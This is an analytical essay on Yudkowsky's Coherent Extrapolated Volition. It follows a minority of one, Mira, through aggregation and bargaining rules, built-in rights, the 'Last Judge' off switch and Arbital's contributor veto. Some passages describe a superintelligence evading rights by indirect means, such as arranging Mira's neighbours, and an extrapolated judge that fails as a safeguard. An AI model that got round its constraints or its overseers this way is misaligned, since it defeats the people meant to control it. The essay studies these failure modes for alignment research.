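Later in the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky takes back part of his proposal because he worries that the rules about coherence and influence would make the starting procedure too hard to replace. Suppose the programmers require 90% agreement for every change, and this turns out to be a bad rule. An 80% majority couldn't remove it, because the rule also governs its own removal. Yudkowsky makes the same point about compromise, which is almost impossible to abolish if people first have to compromise on how to abolish it.

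Yudkowsky suggests that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely. He would like to live in a world where people have to compromise when they write rules, but not when they decide how to write them. He reclassifies the rules about coherence and influence as "auxiliary dynamics", his name for optional features of a pleasant world. The small set of background rules also falls into this category. The coherence rules might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they don't make it too rigid or require unrealistic unanimity before people can move to something better.

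This weakens the protection the rules seemed to give Mira. She and her allies might be able to block a plan about music but not a plan to replace the procedure, and the new procedure could remove their power to block anything else.

Some protection remains, because under the definition of CEV the AI still acts where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Yudkowsky uses the example of the 60% and the 10% to explain that phrase, so he may have meant it to apply even if the more detailed rules changed. But elsewhere he writes as if a majority would decide. For instance, he would let the majority of extrapolated volitions choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and he tells a worried questioner that CEV makes certain matters a majority vote instead of an inalienable right. Programmers who followed the paper could reasonably build either a version with this protection or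 one that follows the majority.

The difference between the coherence rules and a majority vote could decide what happens to Mira. Suppose 55% of extrapolated people mildly prefer a new procedure that helps everyone grow towards harder pleasures, 10% strongly oppose it, and the rest don't care. The procedure would pass under a majority vote, but the 10% might well block it under the coherence rules.

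Yudkowsky wrote that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. He considered this a real possibility but still declined to rule it out by adding rights to the starting procedure. The majority in Mira's case could vote to change her without being selfish, because they sincerely believed she would thank them for it.

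## How other ways of combining people treat a minority of one

Programmers who distrusted both coherence and majority vote could use another rule to combine people's extrapolated wishes. Suppose Mira lives among 99 other people. Her welfare is 10 if she lives simply and 0 if the AI makes her live differently. Each of the others has a welfare of 10 if she lives simply and slightly more if she doesn't, because they share her neighbour's view that nobody should spend a whole life on light comedies. The AI knows all these numbers.

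### Majority, sum and maximin

In a majority vote Mira loses by 99 to 1, whether the others gain a great deal or almost nothing.

A utilitarian AI would add up everyone's welfare and choose the larger total. If Mira lives simply, the total is 100 × 10 = 1,000. If changing her would raise the other 99 people to 10.05 each, the total would fall to 99 × 10.05 = 994.95, so the AI leaves her alone. If it would raise them to 10.2 each, the total would be 99 × 10.2 = 1,009.8, so the AI changes her. The AI changes her whenever each of the others gains more than about 0.101, which is her loss of 10 divided among 99 people. With 8 billion others, the threshold would be little more than a billionth of a point each. Adding up welfare therefore protects Mira fairly well in a village, but hardly at all on a planet where everyone slightly prefers that she change.

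Maximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. That person has 10 if Mira lives simply and 0 if she doesn't, so maximin favors leaving her alone in both cases, even if the others would each gain 1,000. But it protects her only if changing her would make her the worst-off person. If one of the 99 were ill and at −3, and changing Mira would raise him to −2.9, maximin would favor changing her, because even at 0 she would be better off than he is.

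### Comparing how much people care

The best-known argument for adding up welfare is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which means that outcomes can be given numbers, called utilities, such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. He assumed the same of the group's preferences, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows that the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Anyone who prefers maximin has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

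The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Mira would make the same choices whether her scale ran from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 20, because the numbers only describe how she ranks prospects. This matters in the 10.2 case, where the others gain 19.8 points in total and Mira loses 10. If the AI doubles her weight, her loss counts as 20 and the AI leaves her alone. We can't tell from anyone's choices whether her weight should be one or two, so somebody has to judge whether losing her way of life is fifty times as bad for Mira as putting up with it is for her neighbour.

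Even an AI that could read brains would need a reason to treat equal brain activity as equal welfare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that describing people's values with utility numbers overlooks the possibility that even one person's values can't be compared on a single scale, and that a rational person need not obey expected utility theory. If so, Harsanyi's first assumption fails.

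Another approach avoids judging the intensity of preferences by rescaling everyone's utilities so that they vary equally across the available options. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) describes a man called Bob who gives the top score to exactly one option and the bottom score to all the others, and who would therefore take control of an AI that used this approach.

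Suppose there are a million options. An ordinary person rates about half of them near the top and half near the bottom, so after rescaling to a variance of 1, her good options are worth 2 points more than her bad ones. Bob's scores hardly vary, so the same rescaling stretches them until his favourite is about 1,000 points above the rest. He can then outvote nearly 500 people who consider it the worst option. To outvote 8 billion such people, he would need about 3 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg points out that an AI choosing what successor to build has far more options than that, since it could, for instance, give each person's delegate any number of votes up to 10²⁰.

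Rescaling could also help Mira. If 99% of the options leave her alone, the few that don't will score about 10 points below the rest for her, instead of 2. But this protection depends on how many options the AI happens to list, not on how much she would mind.

### Bargaining, and what happens if it fails

An AI could instead look for a deal that everyone would accept. John Nash described the standard model of bargaining in 1950. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) explains that the parties choose from a set of possible outcomes and get a fixed fallback, called the disagreement point or negotiation baseline, if they can't agree. Nash's rule selects the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over the baseline. That product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so the rule avoids such outcomes.

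Suppose everyone gets 0 if the talks fail. Changing Mira completely then gives a product of zero, while leaving her alone gives 10 multiplied by itself a hundred times, and she wins. But the AI could also make her live differently on some evenings only. If x is the share of evenings she loses, she has 10(1 − x) and each of the others has 10 + 0.2x in the 10.2 case. The product

10(1 − x) × (10 + 0.2x)⁹⁹

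is largest at x = 0.49, so Mira loses almost half her evenings. In the 10.05 case the product is largest at x = 0, and she keeps them all.

Other bargaining rules divide the evenings differently. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which drops one of Nash's axioms, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the 10.2 case, Mira loses about one evening in fifty under this rule.

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects that Nash's rule can choose a lottery between outcomes that are not equally good, when a rational decision-maker would take the better one. On this view, if leaving Mira alone is better for the group than changing her, the AI should never toss a coin to decide. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond made the opposite complaint about Harsanyi's theorem. When two people want something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them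 outright, but a weighted sum doesn't distinguish between the two.

The baseline matters more to Mira than the choice between these rules. If everyone stays as they are now when talks fail, she already has 10 and can refuse any change, and the others have nothing to offer her in this example. If the majority gets its way when talks fail, the others already have 10.2 and can refuse to leave her alone.

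Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, studied a third possibility for two parties, in which, if they fail to agree, one of them is picked at random to decide. With a hundred people, Mira has a 1% chance of deciding, worth 0.1 to her on average, while each of the others can expect 10.198 in the 10.2 case. She would refuse a deal that gave her no evenings, and the others would refuse one that gave her all of them. The only division that both sides accept gives her one evening in a hundred.

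| Rule | Others gain 0.05 each | Others gain 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Mira loses every evening | Mira loses every evening |
| Sum | Keeps every evening | Loses every evening |
| Maximin | Keeps every evening | Keeps every evening |
| Nash, everyone gets 0 if talks fail | Keeps every evening | Loses 49 in 100 |
| Nash, nothing changes if talks fail | Keeps every evening | Keeps every evening |
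| Nash, a random person decides if talks fail | Loses 99 in 100 | Loses 99 in 100 |

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) says that needing a baseline is not a significant assumption, because judging the value of doing nothing is much like judging any other action. That is reasonable when people know what will happen if they do nothing. But here "doing nothing" could mean that the superintelligence exists but never acts, that its makers never switch it on, or that somebody else builds a worse one, and each would give Mira a different bargaining position.

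### Trading votes in a parliament

Mira does badly under several of these rules because the group is deciding only one question and she has nothing to trade. The parliamentary model gives her more options. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed it for deciding how to act when you don't know which moral theory is correct. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed a version with proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Arbital suggests that CEV could use the parliamentary model to let a minority put much of its limited influence into the decision it cares about most.

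Suppose each of the hundred people has one delegate. If the delegates vote only on Mira's evenings, she has a 1% chance of keeping them. But suppose they also have to settle 50 questions about the shared world, such as how bright the street lamps should be. The other 99 people agree on all 50, and each of them values getting their way on a question at 1 point. Mira mildly disagrees with them and values getting her way on a question at 0.1 points.

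Mira's single vote gives her a 1% chance of winning each question, so each of the others loses 0.01 per question on average, or 0.5 over all 50. She can offer to vote with them on everything if they vote to leave her alone. In the 10.2 case, each of them would lose 0.198 by giving up a 99% chance of gaining 0.2, for a net gain of about 0.3. Mira gives up 0.05 and gains 9.9, so everyone is better off. With fewer than 20 such questions, the others would lose more from the deal than they gained, so they would refuse.

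The deal depends on chance. Under majority rule, 99 people who agree don't need Mira's vote, so they have no reason to offer her anything for it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) reports a similar result from simulated agents trained on trolley problems, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several. Two moral theories voted on what each agent should do. When the agent faced a single problem, the theory it considered more likely decided the outcome, whatever the stakes. When it faced two problems, the stakes began to affect the outcome. In a harder problem with a compromise option, the theories almost never chose the compromise against a known opponent, but they did reach compromises after training against an unknown one.

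A parliament would help other people with strong feelings too. Mira's neighbour could save up his influence in the same way and use it to change her. Separate votes could also give the AI circular preferences, where it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The delegates could avoid this by voting once, on which successor AI to build. Mira could still trade, because each possible successor would have a policy on both street lamps and her evenings.

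### When failure means a random dictator

In the version of the parliament that Arbital adopted for CEV, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote, although it won't. Each must therefore consider the chance that any one of them will become dictator if they fail to agree. Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this gives enormous power to people who want others to suffer.

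Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who believe that everybody else is a heretic and deserves the worst suffering an AI can devise. They sincerely want this and are not bluffing to get a better deal. But they would give up a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the worst punishment is bad enough, the heretics' delegates will vote for the lesser one to avoid even a small chance of the worst, and the lesser one can still be horrific. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so better delegates would not solve the problem.

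Yudkowsky worked through a simpler case in a note that he added to Arbital's account in 2023. Let a good future be worth 1 to an ordinary person, getting nothing be worth 0, and hell be worth −100. If 1% of people are "trolls" who would create hell for everyone else, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the others. That is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 99% would therefore rather let the trolls have all the world's resources, on condition that they harm nobody, than see the negotiations fail.

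More generally, if trolls make up a share s of the population and hell is h times as bad as a good future is good, the others would give up as much as s × (1 + h) of the value of that future. If h = 100 and 1% of people are trolls, this comes to 1.01, so the others would give up everything. If 0.1% are trolls, they would give up about a tenth of the value. A single troll among 8 billion people could demand everything only if hell were about 8 billion times as bad as a good future is good.

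Mira has the opposite problem. She could bargain with the parliament to get her evenings back only because the others would have lost something if she had got her way about the street lamps. If she had no wishes about the shared world and would leave everybody alone as dictator, nobody would have a reason to offer her anything, because this baseline rewards people for the harm they would do.

The fanatics could also divide their opponents. In the comments on his 2023 post, Cederborg imagines them sparing heretics who agree to convert and vote to punish the rest. If the heresy were a love of light comedies, Mira's less devoted friends could save themselves by voting to punish her.

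He also compares two animal rights activists who sound alike in conversation. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff wants to punish people who keep eating meat after understanding the arguments. Arbital had suggested the parliament as a way for people like Todd to protect animals, but one Jeff would have more power in it than a great many Todds.

Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

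### Whether such people would have that power

Some readers thought Cederborg had exaggerated the danger. One called it Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts a concession by threatening an enormous but extremely unlikely harm. This reader argued that if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person, and the lesser punishment is already close to it, the heretics have no reason to accept the lesser punishment to avoid the worse one. Cederborg replied that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is not extremely small. He also expected that a superintelligence could devise something far worse than any punishment a human could understand. The reader's argument may rule out the most extreme version of the story, but Yudkowsky's calculation requires only that hell be about a hundred times as bad as a good future is good, which is compatible with a limit.

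Another reader suspected that nobody's extrapolated volition would be fanatical in this way, because people who advocate eternal torment are confused and would change their minds on reflection. He added, without much confidence, that true fanatics are rare and that future minds might be designed to feel suffering no more strongly than happiness, which would make threats less effective.

If he is right about reflection, the worst cases disappear. But the baseline would still favour whoever remained most willing to hurt others, even mildly. One commenter noted that the problem would arise with five people sharing cake and spankings if one of them were a sadist. Someone who would be happy to make Mira slightly miserable could ask for a slightly larger share of the cake.

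### Taking away the lottery

The obvious fix is to stop the delegates from treating the vote as a lottery. In his 2025 post, Cederborg argues that this brings back the problem with majorities. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, meaning that it always chooses an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, will choose this one, even though the majority hardly cares about it.

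Real majorities seldom go that far, partly because persecuting half the population could start a civil war, and few people would risk that for something they consider rather nice. A superintelligence could carry out the persecution without the majority risking or giving up anything. Cederborg argues more generally that rules that work tolerably among humans often depend on restraints like these, which people forget when they apply the rules to AI.

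Delegates who thought the minority might win would drop the plan at once. The lottery therefore protects minorities, including Mira in the street lamp example, from indifferent majorities, but it also gives the fanatics their power. A designer who wants only the protection has to change something other than the lottery.

Failure could instead mean whatever the parties could do to each other without an agreement, as in real negotiations. But a reader of the 2023 post observed that a strong party might then prefer to kill the minority that disagrees with it and negotiate with everyone else. Mira would have even less to bargain with.

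### Changes that everyone accepts

Another proposed repair keeps the random dictator but lets him choose only Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, which are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Torturing heretics would make them worse off, so the fanatics could no longer threaten it. Nobody could make Mira live differently either.

Cederborg replies that no Pareto improvements exist for a group as large as humanity, and that two people are enough to rule them all out. One is a fanatic who would rather have no superintelligence than one that lets heretics go unpunished, and the other is a heretic who objects to being punished. Whether or not the AI punishes the heretic, one of them is worse off than with no superintelligence. The dictator then has nothing to choose from, however many other options the AI can think of.

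A reader answered with an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one piece of cake each, and the AI can make twenty more. The fanatic gains a point for every piece he receives and loses a point for every piece a heretic receives. If he gets eleven of the new pieces and each heretic gets one, he gains two points overall, and everyone is better off. When resources are plentiful, the AI can compensate spiteful people for other people's gains.

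This works if compensation can win the fanatic over. Cederborg's fanatic can't be won over, because he objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, and no amount of cake changes that. The reader doubted that such a view would survive extrapolation, and at first put the chance that no Pareto improvements exist at about 20%. The reader later accepted the argument for the baseline in the original proposal, because the fanatic objects to launching the AI at all.

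He then suggested comparing each change with a world in which the AI already exists but does nothing. Cederborg answered that a second fanatic might not consider an inactive AI to be ruling anything, and would object as soon as it acted. The reader found this fanatic less convincing. The belief does seem rather specific, but only one person in 8 billion would need to hold it.

Cederborg has not shown that anyone like this would remain after extrapolation. But if even one such person did, an AI under this rule would do nothing for anybody. Mira would keep her evenings, since nobody could change her, but the AI could not help her keep the old recordings playable or do anything about the diseases that might cut her life short.

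### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg thinks all these proposals fail for the same reason, and his main example is close to Mira's case. In it, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who likes doing so. Everybody else wants him to stop being that kind of person. They all feel equally strongly, and the AI could change him without side effects. Nobody has any opinion about personal autonomy or about whether the group should get its way.

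According to Cederborg, an AI that leaves Dave alone in this situation is not doing what the group wants, on any reasonable definition. An AI that changes him has adopted a preference about Dave that Dave had no real influence over. Cederborg would give each person real influence over the AI's preferences about them, and he concludes that doing so is incompatible with building an AI that does what a group wants.

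Whether Cederborg is right depends partly on what counts as doing what a group wants. Nash bargaining leaves Dave alone if the baseline, meaning what happens when the talks fail, is that nothing changes, and the AI still uses only the wishes of people in the group. Cederborg could reply that this baseline gives Dave a veto, so the designers' choice of baseline protects him, not what the group wants. That seems correct, but designers have to choose some baseline, and any baseline favours somebody.

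The example also leaves out the people who would be most likely to save Dave in practice, those who object to changing anyone's harmless preferences. Suppose 50 of Mira's 99 companions would each feel 0.3 points worse about living in a world where the AI changes people against their will. That loss outweighs the 0.2 points they would gain from her giving up comedies, so they would vote with her, and she would win 51 to 49.

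## Whether individual rights should be built in from the start

Mira wins that vote by only two people, and only because half of her companions dislike what the AI would do to her. If one of them stopped minding, the vote would be tied. A right would protect her no matter how the others felt. For example, the programmers could write into the starting procedure that the AI may not change anyone's tastes without that person's permission.

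Yudkowsky considered guarantees like this in 2004 and decided against them. He also rejected a more radical option, an "individual dynamic", in which the AI would extrapolate each person separately and give each their own wish, under fixed rules for how people's wishes interact. CEV instead combines everyone's extrapolated volitions into one decision. Adding a few rights to CEV would be a compromise between the two.

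### Why Yudkowsky started with the collective

Yudkowsky's main argument for starting with a collective procedure is that it allows mistakes to be corrected. Extrapolated humanity could decide that everyone should go their own way, and the AI would then switch to an individual procedure. The reverse switch would be impossible, because under an individual procedure nobody has authority over the rules that everyone lives by. If the programmers got those rules wrong, people would have to live with the mistake forever. Yudkowsky calls this "a one-way hatch" and writes that he would have advocated the individual procedure if the hatch had opened in the other direction.

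To build in individual rights from the start, the programmers would have to settle permanently who counts as an individual before anyone switches the AI on, and they might get it wrong. CEV starts with the people alive today, who can later decide whether to include chimpanzees.

Infants are a harder case because Yudkowsky doubts that anything in a six-month-old's mind corresponds to the idea of becoming an adult human. That idea comes from the baby's genes and parents. An AI that faithfully extrapolated the baby's own wishes might turn it into a vastly more capable infant that its parents would not recognise as their child. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might also lack the moral and social complexity to want what most of us would call rescue.

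Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know that this would be wrong. He imagines a thirty-second-century civilisation that contains far stranger minds and sees no reason to interfere with the infants. Or humanity might define a range of acceptable minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it, as a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to do next. That would save the baby, but it could be bad for Mira if the majority thought a love of light comedies was childish.

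He also had doubts about forbidding people to affect one another without consent. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest such effect, but came to think this would destroy much of human nature, including parts he values. A narrower right would avoid most of this problem. Under it, Mira's neighbour could still annoy her by practising arias at night, but nobody could rewire her to enjoy them.

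### Whether the hatch opens only one way

An individual procedure could let people change the rules by consent, but this would be nearly useless if everyone had to agree. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one in a billion chance of refusing a change, the chance that nobody refused would be only about 1 in 3,000.

But people could also form a collective without waiting for everyone to join. Suppose 95% of them agree to be bound by majority vote, while Mira and the rest stay out. The 95% then have their collective procedure and lack only power over people who refused to join. Mira's right is meant to keep that power from them, so in her case its absence is hardly a flaw in the rules.

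Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for shared things and for those who can't consent. A single company that refused to join could keep launching satellites into everyone's night sky, and a baby can't agree to join. If the programmers had mistakenly given companies rights, no one could remove those rights unless the companies agreed.

The programmers could instead allow 90% of people to amend the rules. That majority could then add or remove rights, but Mira's right would last only until 90% of people opposed it.

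Yudkowsky relies on the possibility of moving from a collective procedure to an individual one, which would require the majority to give up its power to coerce. Mira's neighbours might do so because they value freedom, or because each of them fears being in the minority on some other question. The second reason is weaker than it is in ordinary politics. People who write constitutions don't know who will need protection later, but a superintelligence could often predict it, and a majority that knew it would stay a majority would have little self-interested reason to protect minorities.

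A collective procedure can also make decisions that are hard to reverse. If the majority takes away some people's votes, those people can't vote to get them back. If it changes Mira into an opera lover, one fewer person would object to the change. Yudkowsky is right that a collective procedure can, in principle, turn into an individual one, but the people Mira needs protection from would determine whether that happened in time to help her.

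### What a selfish majority could do

Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice after extrapolation. He suggests that 20% could be enough to explain all the famous acts of kindness people remember. The other 80% wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, because they are selfish. But they might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. That rule would harm none of the voters, and only the 20% who care about fairness would mind.

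If 80% of people were selfish, they might disenfranchise the others or make them selfish too. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, though he calls his evidence for this worthless. He still wouldn't adjust the starting procedure to prevent this outcome, because every addition makes the procedure more complicated and might forbid something that makes more sense than the programmers realise. He thinks programmers who intend to keep adjusting CEV until it gives the answers they like might as well abandon it.

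Protecting only the vote would be a smaller addition. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, argues that democracy requires individuals to have and regularly use a right to take part in making the laws, which he calls "the right of rights". If he is right, a majority that disenfranchises a minority isn't simply exercising its democratic powers. Programmers who accepted this could make everyone's place in the extrapolation permanent without deciding any other moral question.

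This would stop the 80% from removing the 20%, but not from making them selfish, since selfish people can still vote. It would do little for Mira, who can take part in every decision and still lose 99 to 1.

### Rovner's objection

In an exchange with Yudkowsky printed at the end of the 2004 paper, Christian Rovner worried that nothing in the procedure ruled out 80% of people disenfranchising the rest. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, since they aren't recorded anywhere else. If most of extrapolated humanity didn't share the belief, the majority might win. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him.

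Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky said that this was an individual dynamic. Rovner then concluded that he must be a libertarian and that CEV bothered him because it could coerce people. He added that he didn't impose his libertarianism on others, since it is about not imposing your will. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose it on humankind. Yudkowsky argued that either humanity decides or the programmers do. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, but he wasn't sure enough to settle the matter for everyone.

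Yudkowsky treats a rule against coercion as one more thing programmers might impose. In a sense it is, because Mira's neighbour would have to live under a rule he never chose. But he would lose only the power to change Mira, whereas under majority rule Mira could lose control over her own mind. Rovner's answer is therefore strong for adults with preferences about their own lives. It is weaker for infants, because the word "themselves" doesn't specify whether a baby's future belongs to the baby as it is now or to the adult it would normally become.

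Yudkowsky had another reason for refusing to build in rights. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong, and tries to follow it himself. He wouldn't want them to write in whatever rights they felt sure of. But this test seems less decisive for a right that covers only a person's own mind. If people whose morals you found repugnant were about to switch on a superintelligence, you would probably be relieved to hear that it couldn't alter anyone's tastes without permission.

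Yudkowsky thought the future should have rights. He guessed that the procedure chosen to replace the initial dynamic would have a built-in bill of rights, and that extrapolated humanity might permanently impose it on every later procedure. He expected the majority to say afterwards that nobody should have put those rights to a vote. But he thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

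### A wrong right or a missing one

An error rate of three in ten doesn't by itself show that programmers should leave rights out. The decision also depends on how likely people are to get a good right without the programmers' help, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose a proposed right has a 30% chance of being a mistake and, if it is a good one, a 10% chance that extrapolated humanity won't adopt it. Writing it in then carries a 30% risk of imposing a bad right, while leaving it out carries a 7% risk of depriving people of a good one. Writing it in is better only if lacking a good right is more than about four times as bad as being stuck with a bad one. But if the chance that humanity won't adopt a good right is 50%, the second risk rises to 35%, and writing it in is better even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

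Nobody knows the real figures, but experience with democracies may make people too optimistic about what a majority will do. Cederborg's argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* suggests that a majority who hardly care about Mira may leave her alone when changing her takes effort, but not when the AI can do it without any effort from them.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether people can waive the right. If Mira has a right not to be changed and later decides she wants to love opera, she can give permission. The right does lasting harm mainly to people who can't give permission, such as a man with dementia who needs treatment. The programmers could make an exception for him, but they would then have to define who can consent. This brings back Yudkowsky's worry about fixing who counts, though a mistake would affect fewer people than under a fully individual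 procedure.

A more serious problem is that a superintelligence may be able to get around rights. Cederborg argues that a clever AI would find ways past its constraints, so what matters most to a person is what the AI wants for her. If the AI wants Mira to love opera but is forbidden to alter her tastes, it could arrange for her friends to move away and for her only new neighbours to be singers. More prohibitions might stop this plan, but the AI could look for another. Rights are more reliable when the AI has no reason to evade them.

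Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objects to working out a "final" volition in advance, though he doesn't ask for rights. He would have a superintelligence learn what makes people happy or unhappy by continuing to interact with them, and give more weight to unhappiness. Mira could then protest as soon as something went wrong. The word "final" isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, who wanted people to take over more decisions as they grew wiser. But he did expect the programmers to set the AI irrevocably in motion at some point, and a continuing right to complain would be useful after that.

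The extra weight on unhappiness would help Mira less. Even if unhappiness counted ten times as much as happiness, tiny gains to billions of other people could still outweigh her loss. And if the AI changed her so that she enjoyed the opera, there would be no unhappiness to count.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky told Rovner that the programmers could at most appoint someone with an off switch. As he put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In his view, programmers who adjust a running CEV to suit themselves are taking over the world, but anyone may refuse to take part in a project.

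The Last Judge would be a person known for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before launch and answers 1 or 0. Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a person would be necessary, and warned that the arrangement would be hard to set up safely. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the future they were about to create.

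Limiting the judge to a single yes or no is meant to prevent two kinds of failure. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who looked at the outcome of their own CEV would be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle, and might override it. But if they refused to look on principle, a flaw in their program could turn the world into paperclips. A judge who can only approve or reject the outcome could prevent the second failure without being able to add glorious deaths in battle.

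The judge would also have to approve of things that horrified him. Yudkowsky imagines showing the United States of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks something about a good future is bound to shock us too, so a judge who rejected everything shocking would be useless. But a judge chosen for his ability to overlook his own horror may also overlook what happens to Mira, and he might not be horrified at all if he saw her applauding at the opera.

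He probably wouldn't see Mira at all. Spending one second on each of 8 billion people would take him more than 250 years without sleep. If he looked at 1,000 people chosen at random instead, he would almost certainly notice a harm that affected one person in a hundred, but his chance of seeing Mira would be one in 8 million.

The AI could give the judge a list of everyone whose tastes it planned to change against their present wishes. But someone would have to think of asking for that list, and programmers who had thought of it could forbid the changes instead. Even if the judge saw Mira's name on the list, he would have to choose between accepting her loss and rejecting a future in which, perhaps, nobody aged or starved. With 8 billion people to consider, he would reject every future if he refused whenever anyone lost something.

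A refusal might not help her either. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, since a team that tried sixteen versions would be choosing the result for itself. For the later attempts he suggests extrapolating an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Neither extrapolation would include Mira, and a generic human is unlikely to share her tastes.

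In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg considers a version in which the judge is himself extrapolated, and describes how this safeguard could fail. Suppose the programmers misunderstand what a human mind is, so they extrapolate something slightly different from the person they chose. The extrapolated judge is clever enough to know that it didn't come from a human, feels that it has no right to veto a human project, and approves the launch. The original person shares the programmers' misunderstanding, so he doesn't object, and neither does the AI, because the flawed procedure defines its goal.

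This story is very specific, but the programmers could easily make the same mistake in both the AI and the check. A check can also fail for more ordinary reasons. If the judge kept refusing and a rival team was about to launch something worse, sensible people might decide the off switch was faulty and disconnect it.

Cederborg accepts that a judge could catch a broken AI and perhaps some bad goals, and compares the judge to a seat belt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes crashing safe. But he argues that an ordinary person could be worse off with the judge if the AI would form preferences about her that she can't influence. By preventing cruder failures, the judge might help the designers complete an AI whose goals include hurting her. She has reason to fear the judge if the outcome could be worse than death. Mira is better off with a judge, because a broken AI would probably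 kill her, whereas her neighbours only want to take her to the opera.

### Letting the contributors vote

Arbital later added a check against selfish majorities. In its example, 90% of people would gain so much from ruling over artificial beings that a minority's objection couldn't stop them. The people who funded and built the AI are in that minority and would regret having helped.

Arbital proposes that the AI should proceed in three stages.

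1. It extrapolates everyone and works out what they would have it do.
2. It extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets them accept or reject the whole result. If they accept, the AI goes ahead.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. The contributors vote on this version too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

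The AI also removes some strategic thinking. It extrapolates people as if they weren't worried about the check, so that fear of a veto can't shape the first result. It then has the contributors judge only whether that result is too horrible to allow, not whether they might prefer the fallback.

Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice, because someone who would act against everyone else if he had the power can hardly complain when the contributors act against that part of him. The fallback should apply to the slave-owners and also to an 80% majority that would disenfranchise the other 20% out of selfishness.

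The fallback removes indifference to other people, so it would probably not apply to Mira's neighbour, whose concern for her welfare is the threat. He might have read every argument about simple pleasures and sincerely believe that she will thank him. The contributors might object on her behalf if they valued freedom highly, but they too would have to accept or reject an entire future, and they may not find a kind world without light comedies too horrible to allow.

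The fallback could even remove some of Mira's own influence. If she had unlimited power, she might run a bath, put on a song and leave everybody else alone. She would harm nobody, but she might not bother to find out what other people wanted or how they were doing. Arbital's detailed description leaves out decisions made this way, so an AI that followed it literally could disregard part of what Mira wants while still counting her neighbour's hopes for her.

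## Giving each person control over preferences about their own life

Arbital's fallback would still count the wish that threatens Mira, which is her neighbour's hope that she will grow out of her comedies. Programmers could instead have the AI ignore that wish, and then it would have no reason to look for a way round her rights.

Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) reviews rules of this kind, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called "input filters". Most come from attempts to repair utilitarianism.

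### Ignoring what people want for others

The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the problem with a majority so prejudiced that it dislikes even knowing that a small minority exists. Adding up everyone's welfare may then favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism, answered that no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang replies that a large number of people can make up for the weakness of their desires, as happens when billions of people mildly wish that Mira would change.

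In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting people's personal preferences (about what they themselves do or get) and ignoring their external preferences (about what others do or get). His example was a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances or because he despises black people, and Dworkin would count only the first reason. If the second also counted, people's prospects would depend partly on how much others respected them or their way of life.

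In the village of a hundred, the other 99 people would each gain 0.2 points if Mira gave up her simple life. If those gains come entirely from preferences about her, Dworkin's rule removes them all. Nothing then outweighs her loss of 10 points, and she keeps her evenings whether the AI adds up welfare or holds a vote. The rule also removes the wishes of companions who would object on her behalf, but she no longer needs their support.

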